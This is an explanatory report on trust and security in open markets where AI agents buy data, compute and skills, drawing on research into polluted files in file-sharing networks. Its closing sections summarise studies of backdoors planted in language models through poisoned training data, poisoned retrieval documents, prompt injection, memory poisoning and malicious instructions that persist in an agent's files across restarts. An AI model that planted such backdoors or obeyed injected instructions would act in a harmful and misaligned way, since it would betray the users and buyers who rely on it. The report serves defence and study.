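# Security and trust in open markets where AI agents trade data and compute

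## Open markets for AI agents and the file-sharing networks before them

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts through software tools for a person or organisation, called its principal. Since 2025 a growing number of agents have had money to spend. A developer puts a small sum in the agent's wallet, and the agent buys what it needs as it works, such as fresh web data, computing power, an answer from a stronger model, or a skill (a package of instructions and code that gives it a new ability). Some of this buying takes place in open markets, where anyone can trade under an identity they create and no operator admits, ranks or expels traders.

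In the peer-to-peer (P2P) file-sharing networks of the 2000s, members served files directly to one another instead of through a central server, and usually nobody checked who they were or what they shared. Researchers measured how attackers exploited this and which defences worked. Their research makes these networks a useful, though limited, precedent for open markets where AI agents also deal with strangers.

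### One trade from start to finish

Suppose an engineering firm asks its AI agent to build software that spots cracks in photographs of bridges. The agent needs labelled photographs and an hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains such software. It has no existing supplier for either, so it has to find sellers, decide whether to trust them, pay them, take delivery and leave reviews.

Two protocols let the agent talk to sellers once it has found them. Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) handles communication between agents. Each agent publishes an AgentCard, a file that describes its skills, and the protocol carries the messages and tracks the task to its end. Anthropic's MCP (Model Context Protocol) lets an agent look up tools and data sources and call them in a standard format. The GPU seller might run an A2A agent, and the photograph seller might offer an MCP tool. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026)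 point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that both protocols define how the parties communicate but don't establish whether those parties deserve trust.

ERC-8004 is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a proposed standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains (shared public ledgers). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published a first draft in August 2025, and the contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. There are three registries, each of them a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out its rules automatically:

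- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's services and where to reach them. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer to somebody else. The registry also records a wallet for payments, and the contract clears that entry when the identity changes hands.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. A client writes a score and can add two tags that name what the score measures, such as uptime or success rate. The contract refuses scores from the agent's own owner or operators. A client can revoke a score later, but the old record stays visible.
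- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might re-run the job with a deposit at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof or an attestation (a signed statement from secure hardware about which program it is running). Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of this registry by mid-May 2026.

*Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) sketches one way for an agent to choose from a list of candidate sellers. The search service first drops every seller that fails a hard requirement, for instance because the listing has expired or its signature is invalid. It then scores the rest on a weighted sum of relevance, service quality and hints of trustworthiness, minus cost, with weights that the buyer sets. The buyer keeps a shortlist in case its first choice fails a later check.

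Payment runs over x402, a protocol that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025:

1. The agent requests the photographs from the seller's web server.
2. The server returns status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's standards had long reserved and hardly anyone used. The price and the seller's wallet address come with it.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.
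4. A facilitator, a go-between service, checks the authorisation, posts the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the photographs.

No person approves any of the steps. The GPU hour could be bought in a similar way, although its final cost may not be known in advance. Coinbase's documentation therefore also describes an option for buyers to authorise a maximum and pay only for what they use. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this option in only 259 of some 25,000 listings in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services in June 2026.

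The main reason not to use a card is that the purchases are tiny. More than 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, were for less than ten cents, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Grigera Naón (2026) in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, at which a five-cent purchase would cost about 30 cents in fees. Visa and Mastercard are nevertheless among the 40 founding members of the x402 foundation. Google, OpenAI with Stripe, and Stripe with Tempo have rival standards. But Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, notes that x402 is the only one of the four whose full volume anyone can see on a public ledger. This largely explains why researchers study it so much.

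The agent downloads the photographs, and the GPU seller runs the training job and sends back the trained model. Finally, the agent scores each seller and can attach proof that it paid.

### The jobs of a platform

A central marketplace does a good deal of work that its customers rarely notice. Here is who does that work in the trade above.

| Job | On a central platform | In an open market |
|---|---|---|
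| Admission | Staff check who a seller is before the first sale | Nobody. Anyone with a wallet can register for a network fee |
| Ranking | The operator orders the search results | The buyer's agent, or an outside scoring service that the buyer picks |
| Holding payment | The operator keeps the money until the goods arrive | Nobody by default. The parties can agree to use an escrow contract |
| Disputes | Staff hear both sides and can order a refund | Nobody with power over the money. The buyer can post a bad score and the seller can post a reply |
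| Expulsion | The operator closes the account | Nobody. Each buyer can only refuse to deal with that identity |

The gaps in the right-hand column are deliberate. De Rossi and colleagues leave scoring to outside services and penalties to whichever validation scheme the parties use, and they leave payment out of the standard. In their draft, users even have to check for themselves that an agent's registered web domain matches its AgentCard. They want security to be proportional to what is at risk (their examples run from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis), so they prefer a small common core to one set of rules for everybody. That seems reasonable as engineering, but a buyer who adds nothing to the core gets very little protection.

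Buyers can add escrow, and some on Base do. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a Coinbase escrow contract that authorised 168,506 payments in August 2026 and refunded 70. The contract's main fee-charging processor handled payments that averaged about $32, while the median payment on Base was 0.6 cents. The contract therefore looks more like a checkout for online shops than a protection for agents that buy data by the call.

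Every existing market has at least some operators. Coinbase runs the main catalogue in which sellers list x402 services. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator relayed 64% of the payments on Base, and by Hodge's count 99.6% of all x402 value moved in USDC, which one company, Circle, issues. These firms could turn a trader away, but relaying a payment doesn't involve inspecting the goods, and the five jobs in the table remain mostly undone.

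### How much trade there is

The usual figures for the size of this market come from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026 and over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. The first figure is from the tracker 8004scan and the second from Coinbase. Other counts of identities differ widely. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. A live counter in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) has passed 1.17 million, and ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* puts the total at 1.68 million. Only 87,754 of the registrations in Lehmann's count, about 7%, lead to a working registration file, so these totals don't show how many agents are at work.

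The payments are real transfers on a public ledger, but they are not necessarily purchases. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, made between September 2025 and June 2026 and worth $44.1 million, and traced where the paying wallets got their money. In 21% of the payments, the wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of the payments passed between wallets in one linked cluster, typically with a common source of funds. The remaining 15% went to wallets outside the payer's cluster. Faking volume costs next to nothing because the facilitator pays the network fee, and the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

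Based on the same data, independent trade totalled between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the sum that demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue. The range is wide because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may fund all of their agents from one account, which on the ledger looks much like one person paying themselves.

Hodge analyzed $52.7 million of payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. About half the value, $25.6 million, remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents rather than simple scripts. This estimate may be too low, because an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would count as a script.

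There are signs of growth. Chainalysis measured how long Base wallets waited after their first deposit before paying anyone. In late 2025 the median wait was 73 days, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was only 18 minutes. But a script that someone funds and starts at once would produce the same pattern. Bitquery found that two repeating loops made up 83% of all agent-sized payments in August 2026. Excluding them leaves about 2.2 million payments a month. Most of the $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title came from people moving money between blockchains through a bridge that uses the same kind of signature as agent payments. On Base, about 1,300 sellers received ten or more payments in July, and about three quarters of them were still trading in August. The median seller earned $2.50 that month.

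There is some real trade, probably with a little over a thousand regular sellers on the market's main blockchain, but the volume of circular payments is much larger. A market this small has hardly begun to attract serious attackers, while the file-sharing networks, which had millions of people on them at once, attracted many.

### How the file-sharing networks worked

Napster, which opened in 1999, was only partly a peer-to-peer network. Each user's program sent a list of the songs on their disk to Napster's own servers. The servers responded to each search with the addresses of users who had matching files, and the song then travelled directly between the two users' computers. The central index made searching easy, but it also gave the record labels a company to sue, and Napster shut its network down in July 2001.

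KaZaA, released in 2001, spread the index across its users' computers. The software made some well-connected home computers supernodes. Each ordinary computer sent its file list and searches to a supernode, which passed the searches on to other supernodes. A search now reached only part of the network, and the answers came from strangers' computers.

Later designs rely on content hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given string. Anyone who has the right hash can therefore accept a copy from a stranger after checking that the copy's hash matches.

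A distributed hash table (DHT) uses these strings as addresses. Every computer in the network has a number from the same range as the hashes, and the computers whose numbers are closest to a file's hash store the record of who holds that file. Each computer stores contact details for a few others at various distances. Each step of a lookup moves closer to the hash and, in a typical design, at least halves the remaining distance, so about 20 steps are enough among a million computers. The searcher must already know the exact hash, so a DHT on its own cannot answer a query for "photographs of cracked bridges".

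BitTorrent, also from 2001, cuts a file into pieces. The publisher makes a small torrent file that contains a hash of every piece and the address of a tracker, a server that lists the current downloaders. These downloaders, called a swarm, swap pieces with each other. Each computer favours those that upload to it, and checks every piece against its hash before passing it on. From 2005 a DHT could replace the tracker, but people still had to find the torrent file somewhere, usually on an ordinary, centrally run website.

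### What carries over to agents

Wang and colleagues argue that agent networks resemble BitTorrent in structure but differ in most other ways. A file on BitTorrent is identified by its hash and is the same whoever serves it, so the recipient can check conclusively that it is the right file. An agent sells a capability, whose quality varies with the model version, the load on the machine and the information available. The buyer can only gather evidence about how likely the work is to be good. A file-sharing peer is either online or offline, but an agent can stay online and lose the ability or permission to do the job, because its battery is low or its owner has changed a setting. They call this capability drift, and propose signed listings that expire quickly unless the seller renews them.

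Search also works differently in agent markets. A file-sharing network had to find out who held a known object. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants someone to analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures. No hash exists for that task, so the network has to match descriptions written in ordinary language, which are easy to embellish.

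Of the engineering firm's two purchases, the photographs are a file and the GPU hour is a service. A hash protects the photographs as well as it protected songs on file-sharing networks. The firm could check the training by repeating it, but that would take another GPU hour, and two honest runs on such chips often differ slightly.

The comparison is most misleading about the damage a bad seller can do. Wang and colleagues contrast the corrupt or slow downloads typical of file networks with the leaks of private data and unsafe actions typical of agent networks. This slightly understates the harm on file networks, which also carried viruses, but the difference is real because an agent may hold passwords and a wallet while it reads whatever it has bought. Attackers also have a stronger financial motive, since a fake dataset can earn its price with every sale, whereas file-sharing networks moved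 no money and a fake song earned its maker nothing directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the word "permeability" for how much an agent market and the human economy outside it affect each other, which is a great deal when the market settles in dollar tokens.

Agent markets also have less redundancy than file-sharing networks did. A popular file was stored on thousands of disks, so a downloader could drop a bad source and switch to another. Sellers on x402 mostly run ordinary web servers, each with its own goods, so if the photograph seller disappears, the photographs may no longer be available.

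The problems that came from the file networks' openness, rather than from the goods, do carry over to open agent markets. Anyone could join KaZaA, list anything under any title, come back under a new name, and take without giving, and the same is true of an open agent market. The hash, the file networks' great advantage in this comparison, also had a limit that applies to agents. It identifies a string of bits but doesn't verify the description attached to it. A matching hash shows that the photographs are the ones the seller listed, but their labels can still be wrong. Similarly, someone who searched KaZaA for a song had only the sharer's word that the file was that song.

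## Corrupted files in file-sharing networks

In the early 2000s record companies began to exploit this weakness by paying specialist firms to fill the networks with damaged or mislabelled songs, a practice known as pollution. One such firm, Overpeer, worked for record labels, film studios and games publishers. Shortly before a likely hit came out, Overpeer would alter the song and offer many copies from its own computers. People searching for the song could not tell these copies from good ones and downloaded some of them. Their software normally saved downloads in a folder that it shared with the network, so the next person could get the bad copy from an ordinary user. In 2003 many people who thought they were downloading Madonna's new album heard a foul-mouthed tirade instead, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2006) recount in *Understanding Pollution Dynamics in P2P File Sharing*.

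*Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two methods of corrupting shared music files. Content pollution damages the recording itself. The polluter might cut it short, shuffle it, or, as was popular in 2004, insert tens of seconds of white noise in the middle. Metadata pollution leaves the recording intact but changes its description, for instance by giving an old song the title and artist of a new hit. In an agent market, the equivalent of metadata pollution would be selling road photographs as pictures of bridges.

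Some bad files were accidents. People cut songs short when they copied them from a CD, or recorded them from the radio with the presenter talking over the start.

### The KaZaA measurements

Liang and colleagues built a crawler that could query most of KaZaA's 20,000 to 30,000 supernodes within an hour. On 1 May 2004 they searched for seven recent chart songs, which they had picked without knowing how polluted each one was, and found between 174,000 and 1.8 million copies of each. People had used different settings to copy the songs or had typed in their details differently. This produced thousands of versions, each with its own hash, so an unfamiliar hash was no reason to suspect a file.

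There were too many files to listen to, so the researchers wrote an automatic test. Their program downloaded the most common versions and counted a version as polluted if it would not decode into sound or if its length differed from the CD track's by more than 10%. They then listened to versions that had passed the test for two songs, and found that 17 of 239 versions of "Hey Ya" (7%) and 33 of 412 versions of "Naughty Girl" (8%) were polluted. More than half of these were intact recordings of the wrong song, which this kind of test cannot catch.

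Liang and colleagues add 7 to 8 percentage points to their pollution figures to allow for polluted versions that the test misses. This is too much, because the 7 to 8% applies only to versions that passed the test. If the test flags half of a song's versions, the correction should be about four percentage points. They also say that the test never flags a good file, which seems optimistic, since a radio edit or a long remix could fail the length rule.

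| Song | Polluted copies | Copies with a rating | Polluted share of copies rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Avenue | 19.0% | 1.47% | 7% |
| Hey Ya | 36.9% | 1.82% | 21% |
| Where Is the Love? | 37.6% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Toxic | 51.7% | 1.49% | 2% |
| Tipsy | 60.8% | 1.61% | 17% |
| Naughty Girl | 68.9% | 1.07% | 49% |
| My Band | 76.8% | 0.80% | 52% |

"My Band" had the most copies of the seven songs and "Ocean Avenue" the fewest, which suggests that the polluters concentrated on the most popular music. Old hits were mostly clean. The researchers repeated the crawl in June 2004 for five of them, including "Hey Jude", and for three of the five, fewer than 2% of the copies were polluted. Careless copying would have affected old songs too, so most of the pollution of new ones was probably deliberate.

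The researchers also followed the 100 most common versions of "Hey Ya" and "Naughty Girl" for 19 days. The number of copies rose and fell a good deal, but the polluted share changed little between measurements, by an average of 0.7% for "Hey Ya" and 2.5% for "Naughty Girl". Users were evidently not removing bad copies faster than new ones appeared.

### Why KaZaA's ratings failed

KaZaA had a rating system that could have helped users avoid corrupted files, but fewer than 2% of copies had a rating. Users could mark a file they shared as excellent, average, poor or fit for deletion, and the search results showed a combined rating for each version. Users who rated their files earned points that raised their standing in the network. Liang and colleagues suggest that many users didn't know about this reward, while others ran an unofficial program, KaZaA Lite, which gave everyone the top standing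 anyway.

The few ratings that existed were often wrong. About half of the "Naughty Girl" and "My Band" copies rated excellent or average were polluted. This share tended to be higher for the more polluted songs, though "Toxic" was an exception. Liang and colleagues conclude that the pollution companies gave their own files good ratings. That is plausible, since it would have taken them almost no effort, but the evidence is indirect.

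For all seven songs, a copy with a good rating was less likely to be polluted than one picked at random. But the ratings covered very few files and were least reliable for the two most polluted songs. Polluters also seem to have released new versions faster than users could rate the old ones.

### Why people passed on bad files

It is not obvious why pollution should last. Kumar, Yao and colleagues, in *Fluid Modeling of Pollution Proliferation in P2P Networks*, describe its spread with equations that treat the numbers of good and bad copies as smoothly changing quantities. In their basic model, everyone who wants a song picks a copy at random and checks it some time later. If it is bad, they delete it and try again until they get a good one. Let *K* be the number of bad copies per good copy at the start, and *μ* the rate at which each user checks downloads, per day. If a very large number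 of people want the song, the bad share of the copies they hold after *t* days is

*K*e^(−*μt*) / (1 + *K*e^(−*μt*)).

With one check a day on average and 50 bad copies per good one, 95% of users' copies are bad after one day, 48% after four days and 4% after a week. With only two bad copies per good one, 42% are bad after one day and well under 1% after a week. A polluter therefore does best to start before the song's release, when there are few good copies. In both cases the pollution is nearly gone within about a week, whereas on KaZaA it held steady for 19 days.

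The model's weak point is its assumption that people recognise a bad file when they check it. Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 students in Los Angeles and South Korea, most of them computer science graduates. Over a month in 2005, the students downloaded popular songs, some of which the researchers had altered, and judged whether each file was polluted. They made 65% of their checks within an hour of downloading, but 27% came more than 12 hours later. On a real network, others could have copied the file in the meantime.

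The students spotted poor sound quality easily. But fewer than half recognised false descriptions, and many failed to notice that 30 to 60 seconds were missing from a song they knew. For some kinds of damage, over 70% noticed nothing. These students knew there were fakes and received daily reminders to check, so ordinary users probably did worse.

Lee and colleagues then added imperfect checking to a model that starts with 20 bad copies per good one. If users recognise every fake, the final ratio is 0.05 bad copies per good copy. If they recognise 85% of fakes, it is 1.2, and if they recognise 80%, it is 1.8, so 64% of the copies are bad. These results are much closer to what Liang and colleagues measured, although they also depend on other assumptions, such as that only a quarter of users keep sharing a file after checking it.

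A simpler example shows why checking matters so much. Suppose there are 100 copies of a song and 80 are bad. In each round, as many people download the song as there are copies at the start of the round. Some check what they get, delete it if it is bad and try again until they have a good copy. The others share whatever they got first. If half of the first 100 people check, those 50 all end up with good copies, while the other 50 get 10 good copies and 40 bad ones. There are now 200 copies, of which 120 are bad, so the bad share has fallen from 80% to 60%. After five rounds there are 3,200 copies:

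| People who check before sharing | Bad copies after five rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

Anyone who listens to a file but misses the damage counts as not checking. If nobody checks, the polluter never needs to add another copy, but if half of people check, the polluter has to add 200 bad copies after the first round to bring the share of bad copies back to 80%, and another 800 after the second. The steady pollution on KaZaA could therefore mean that few people checked or that the companies kept adding copies. We can't tell which from Liang and colleagues' data.

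Even people who recognise a fake may go on sharing it. Walsh and Sirer (2006), in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, studied users of Credence, a program that let people vote on whether a file matched its description. Of the 123 users they found who had both shared and voted on the same file, 72% were sharing at least one file they had voted down.

### Malware and fake publishers

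Pollution companies mainly wanted to frustrate people, but criminals used similar methods to take over computers or make money. Kalafut, Acharya and Gupta (2006), in *A Study of Malware in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, modified LimeWire, a popular program for the Gnutella network, to watch the results of other people's searches. For 45 days it downloaded and scanned any programs, compressed archives and Office documents that appeared in them. It found malware in 68% of the results it managed to download. But these file types made up only 7.5% of all results, and nearly half of them were unavailable, so the confirmed malware came to about 3% of everything the searches returned. On OpenFT, a smaller network, only 3% of the downloadable results of these types were infected.

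Three malicious programs accounted for 99% of the infected results on LimeWire, and each nearly always had the same file size. Kalafut and colleagues calculated that blocking those sizes would stop more than 99% of the infected results, while LimeWire's own filter stopped about 6%. However, a malware author could defeat a size-based filter by padding the file.

Many viruses on KaZaA spread by copying themselves into the shared folder of anyone who opened an infected file. The copies had the names of popular programs, so other people downloaded and opened them. *Malware Prevalence in the KaZaA File-Sharing Network* (Shin, Jung and Balakrishnan, 2006) reports that searches based on the names of popular programs returned known viruses in 23% of results in February 2006 and 15% in May. For the chat programs ICQ and Trillian, the May figure was over 70%. The viruses that spread furthest tended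 to use many file names and have many slightly different variants, which made them harder to detect.

BitTorrent's hashes gave no protection against fakes, because the publisher of a fake film also supplied its hashes. Cuevas, Kaune and colleagues (2010), in *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?*, found that fakes made up 30% of the content on The Pirate Bay, then the leading index of torrents, and 25% of the downloads. Other users did not help to upload the fakes, so the publishers had to keep supplying them from their own machines, whereas ordinary users on KaZaA helped polluters distribute their files.

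A year later, *TorrentGuard* (Kryczka, Cuevas and colleagues, 2011) found that the share of fakes had reached 35% among some 29,000 new torrents. The researchers traced nearly half of these fakes to their source, and 90% of the traced fakes came from 20 internet addresses, mostly rented servers. From samples of each publisher's files, they concluded that more than 99% of the fakes led to malware or scams. In a typical scam, the film wouldn't play until the viewer paid by card or signed up for expensive text messages. Anti-piracy firms now produced very few of the fakes. Both BitTorrent studies treat a publisher as fake if The Pirate Bay deleted the account, so they would also count any accounts deleted for other reasons.

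The Pirate Bay acted on users' complaints and typically deleted accounts that posted fake files within a few hours, but the publishers opened new ones. Kryczka and colleagues therefore built a tool that tracked internet addresses. Once The Pirate Bay had deleted three accounts that used the same address, the tool marked everything from that address as fake. It caught about half of the fakes as soon as they appeared. This approach depends on publishers staying at one address, which they did at the time because hiding it would have slowed their uploads.

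### Defences

One defence is to compare a download with a database of fingerprints of authentic recordings. The fingerprint can be based on the sound, so that it matches any version of a song. Liang and colleagues doubted that this would work for long, because they expected polluters to find ways around it. The user also has to download at least part of the file before the comparison, and somebody has to maintain the database.

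An option that takes fewer resources is a list of the hashes of files that somebody has found to be good. KaZaA users posted such lists on websites and message boards. Someone who wants a song needs only one good version, so a list can be useful even if it leaves out many others. Liang and colleagues thought the lists were unlikely to succeed, because people could easily create new versions that were not on any list. A bigger weakness was that rights holders could sue the sites that held the lists.

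KaZaA's hash may also have been a weakness. Liang and colleagues describe it as covering the whole file, but Shin, Jung and Balakrishnan say it covered only the file's length and its first 300 kilobytes, which is about 19 seconds of music at a common sound quality of the time. If Shin and colleagues are right, a polluter could replace the rest of a song with noise of the same length, and the file's hash would still match the one on the list.

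Users can also keep their own blacklists of bad versions. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, this works very well when there is only one good and one bad version, because nobody needs more than two downloads to get the good one. The polluter can respond by making many bad versions, but each then has fewer copies, so people who prefer popular versions are less likely to choose it.

If most people checked files before sharing them, as in the example above, pollution would fall without any new technology. However, checking mainly benefits others, and Liang and colleagues could not say how to motivate people to do it.

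Some systems score the people who share files, as Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina do in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Walsh and Sirer's Credence system scores the files themselves, partly because honest people often share fakes without realising it. Users vote on whether a file matches its description. Each vote is signed and includes the file's hash, so it applies to every copy of that file.

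To stop attackers from winning with sheer numbers of votes, Credence weights each voter by how well their past votes agree with the user's own. The weight is the correlation

θ = (*p* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of positive votes that the two people cast on the files they have both judged, and *p* is the share of those files that both approved. Suppose they have ten files in common, each approved five, and they agree on four of those. Then θ = (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. Someone who votes at random gets a weight near zero, and someone who always votes the opposite way gets −1, so Credence reverses their votes. If two people have judged too few of the same files, Credence can link them through others and multiply the weights along the chain. People who don't vote get little out of the system, because it has nothing to compare others with, and this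 gives them a reason to vote carefully.

Walsh and Sirer released Credence in March 2005 as an extension to LimeWire. Over nine months, they collected about 40,000 votes from some 1,200 users. They then ran typical searches for a day and calculated how Credence would have scored the results. It would have flagged 75% of the fakes, including every fake that at least three computers offered. It would have missed the rest because nobody had voted on them.

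This is probably the best result for any defence that people actually used on these networks, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers compiled their list of fakes by hand from files that Credence users were already sharing, and they looked mainly at the most common files and those that appeared under many names. About 94% of the files with any votes had only one, and Credence could not help with half of the searches. A new fake has no votes, so somebody has to download it before Credence can warn the next person.

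An attacker can also vote honestly on many files to gain influence over ratings and then lie about a few. Walsh and Sirer argue that the honest votes may help users more than the lies hurt them. That argument is reasonable for free songs, but less so in a market where an attacker can sell an expensive fake with one successful lie.

Few people used reputation systems like this, and none of the systems solved the problem of corrupted files. Shin, Reeves and colleagues (2009) wrote in *WINNOWING* that no reputation technique had been notably successful in practice against this kind of pollution. They blamed the difficulty newcomers had in getting started, the ease with which one person could pose as many, and the complexity of the systems. They also found that 27% to 35% of index entries were bogus on Kad, the network they studied. Votes on files do little to solve that problem.

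## Poisoned data, skills and messages among agents

Agents learn from the goods they exchange, rely on them or follow them as instructions, so poisoned goods can do more damage than a polluted song, which mostly wasted its listener's time.

| Item | What a bad one can do | When the harm shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach a model a hidden fault | After training, perhaps only in rare situations |
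| Document or memory | Give an agent false facts or a stranger's instructions | When a later task brings the item up |
| Skill | Steal files and passwords, or misuse the agent's access | At installation, at first use or much later |
| Message | Make an agent act for a stranger and pass the message on | Often within minutes |

As with the fake films on BitTorrent, a matching hash proves only that an item has not changed since the hash was computed. The seller may have poisoned it before then. A matching hash gives even less assurance for a skill, because it does not cover any web pages that the agent consults while using the skill.

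### Training data

Training adjusts a model to fit examples, so anyone who supplies the examples can influence it. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose some of the bridge photographs show a crack with a blue sticker beside it, and the seller has labelled these "no crack". The engineering firm's software might then pass all its tests and still miss any crack with a blue sticker beside it.

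*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

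The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

An agent that buys a dataset is more likely to use it for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one.

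Gibberish is easy to measure, but it may also be easier to teach than a more complex fault, such as misusing a payment tool in one particular situation. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. All the models handled only text, and the largest was small by the standards of 2026.

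A follow-up, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), estimated the chance that a comment an outsider posts on a public web page ends up in a language model's training data. It found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. In a simulation, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of these pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting.

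Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. Models of every size picked up the bias. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring for buyers of finished models, but less so for buyers of data, because a seller controls the whole dataset and does not have to rely on a web crawler to collect the poisoned text.

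A careful buyer might ask to inspect a random sample before paying. If 250 of *N* documents are poisoned and the buyer reads *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about

1 − e^(−250*n*/*N*).

If 250 documents in a dataset of a million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the buyer has to read about 12,000 documents, or 1.2% of the dataset. An attacker doesn't need to poison more documents in a larger dataset, but the buyer still has to read 1.2% of it, so the buyer's work grows with the size of the dataset.

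The buyer must also recognise a poisoned document when it turns up. A page of gibberish is obvious, but one wrong label on a photograph looks like an honest mistake. Sampling works much better against carelessness than against deliberate poisoning. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a sample of 50 photographs will almost certainly include several mislabelled ones. But many sellers won't show even a sample before payment, because they fear buyers will take what they need and leave without paying.

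### Retrieved documents and memories

Agents also look things up as they work, often in a retrieval store. The store turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's question, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A bad document can be false, or it can contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Either kind of document has no effect until the store returns it in response to a question.

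Some document stores screen new documents before adding them. The screening tested in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) looks for documents that would appear in the results of many unrelated questions, a sign of a crude attempt to influence everything. A document aimed at a single question is harder to detect. For 50.6% of 10,200 questions, one such document passed the screening and became the top result. The attack worked more often for unusual questions (61%) than for those that resembled many others (38%). These figures measure only whether the document reaches the agent, which might still distrust it.

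*FORGE* (2026) measured whether planted documents could steer research agents, which gather evidence from many sources and write a report. With five planted documents among ordinary search results, the attack scored an average of 26.4% on the study's measure of success across 25 questions. In a local store with no competing evidence, two or three planted documents were enough for a high score. The attack's success depended on the planted documents' share of everything the agent retrieved, so a small specialist collection is probably more vulnerable than a broad search.

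Detectors have the opposite weakness to the gate. The one in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) becomes less sensitive as fewer retrieved documents support the same answer. A single poisoned document, the kind that got past the gate half the time, remains hard to detect. Even if a store used both tools, an attacker who needs only one document would still have a good chance of succeeding.

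Memory poses a further problem because an agent writes it itself. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and a bad note can affect later work unrelated to its source. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes what Microsoft researchers call "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which an injected instruction is meant to make an assistant keep recommending a particular company. If several agents share a memory, one bad note can reach them all.

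Malicious instructions can stay in an agent's files after it restarts. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and that rereads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. In each of 90 trials, the researchers got a malicious instruction into this file and restarted the agent five times. The instruction was still there at the end of every trial, and on average the agents carried it out again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had reached the file.

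### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can add skills from ClawHub, a public registry that held about 67,000 of them by the end of May 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found code files in only 10% of the registry's skills. Most of the others were just written instructions for the agent, which are difficult to check with tools designed for ordinary software.

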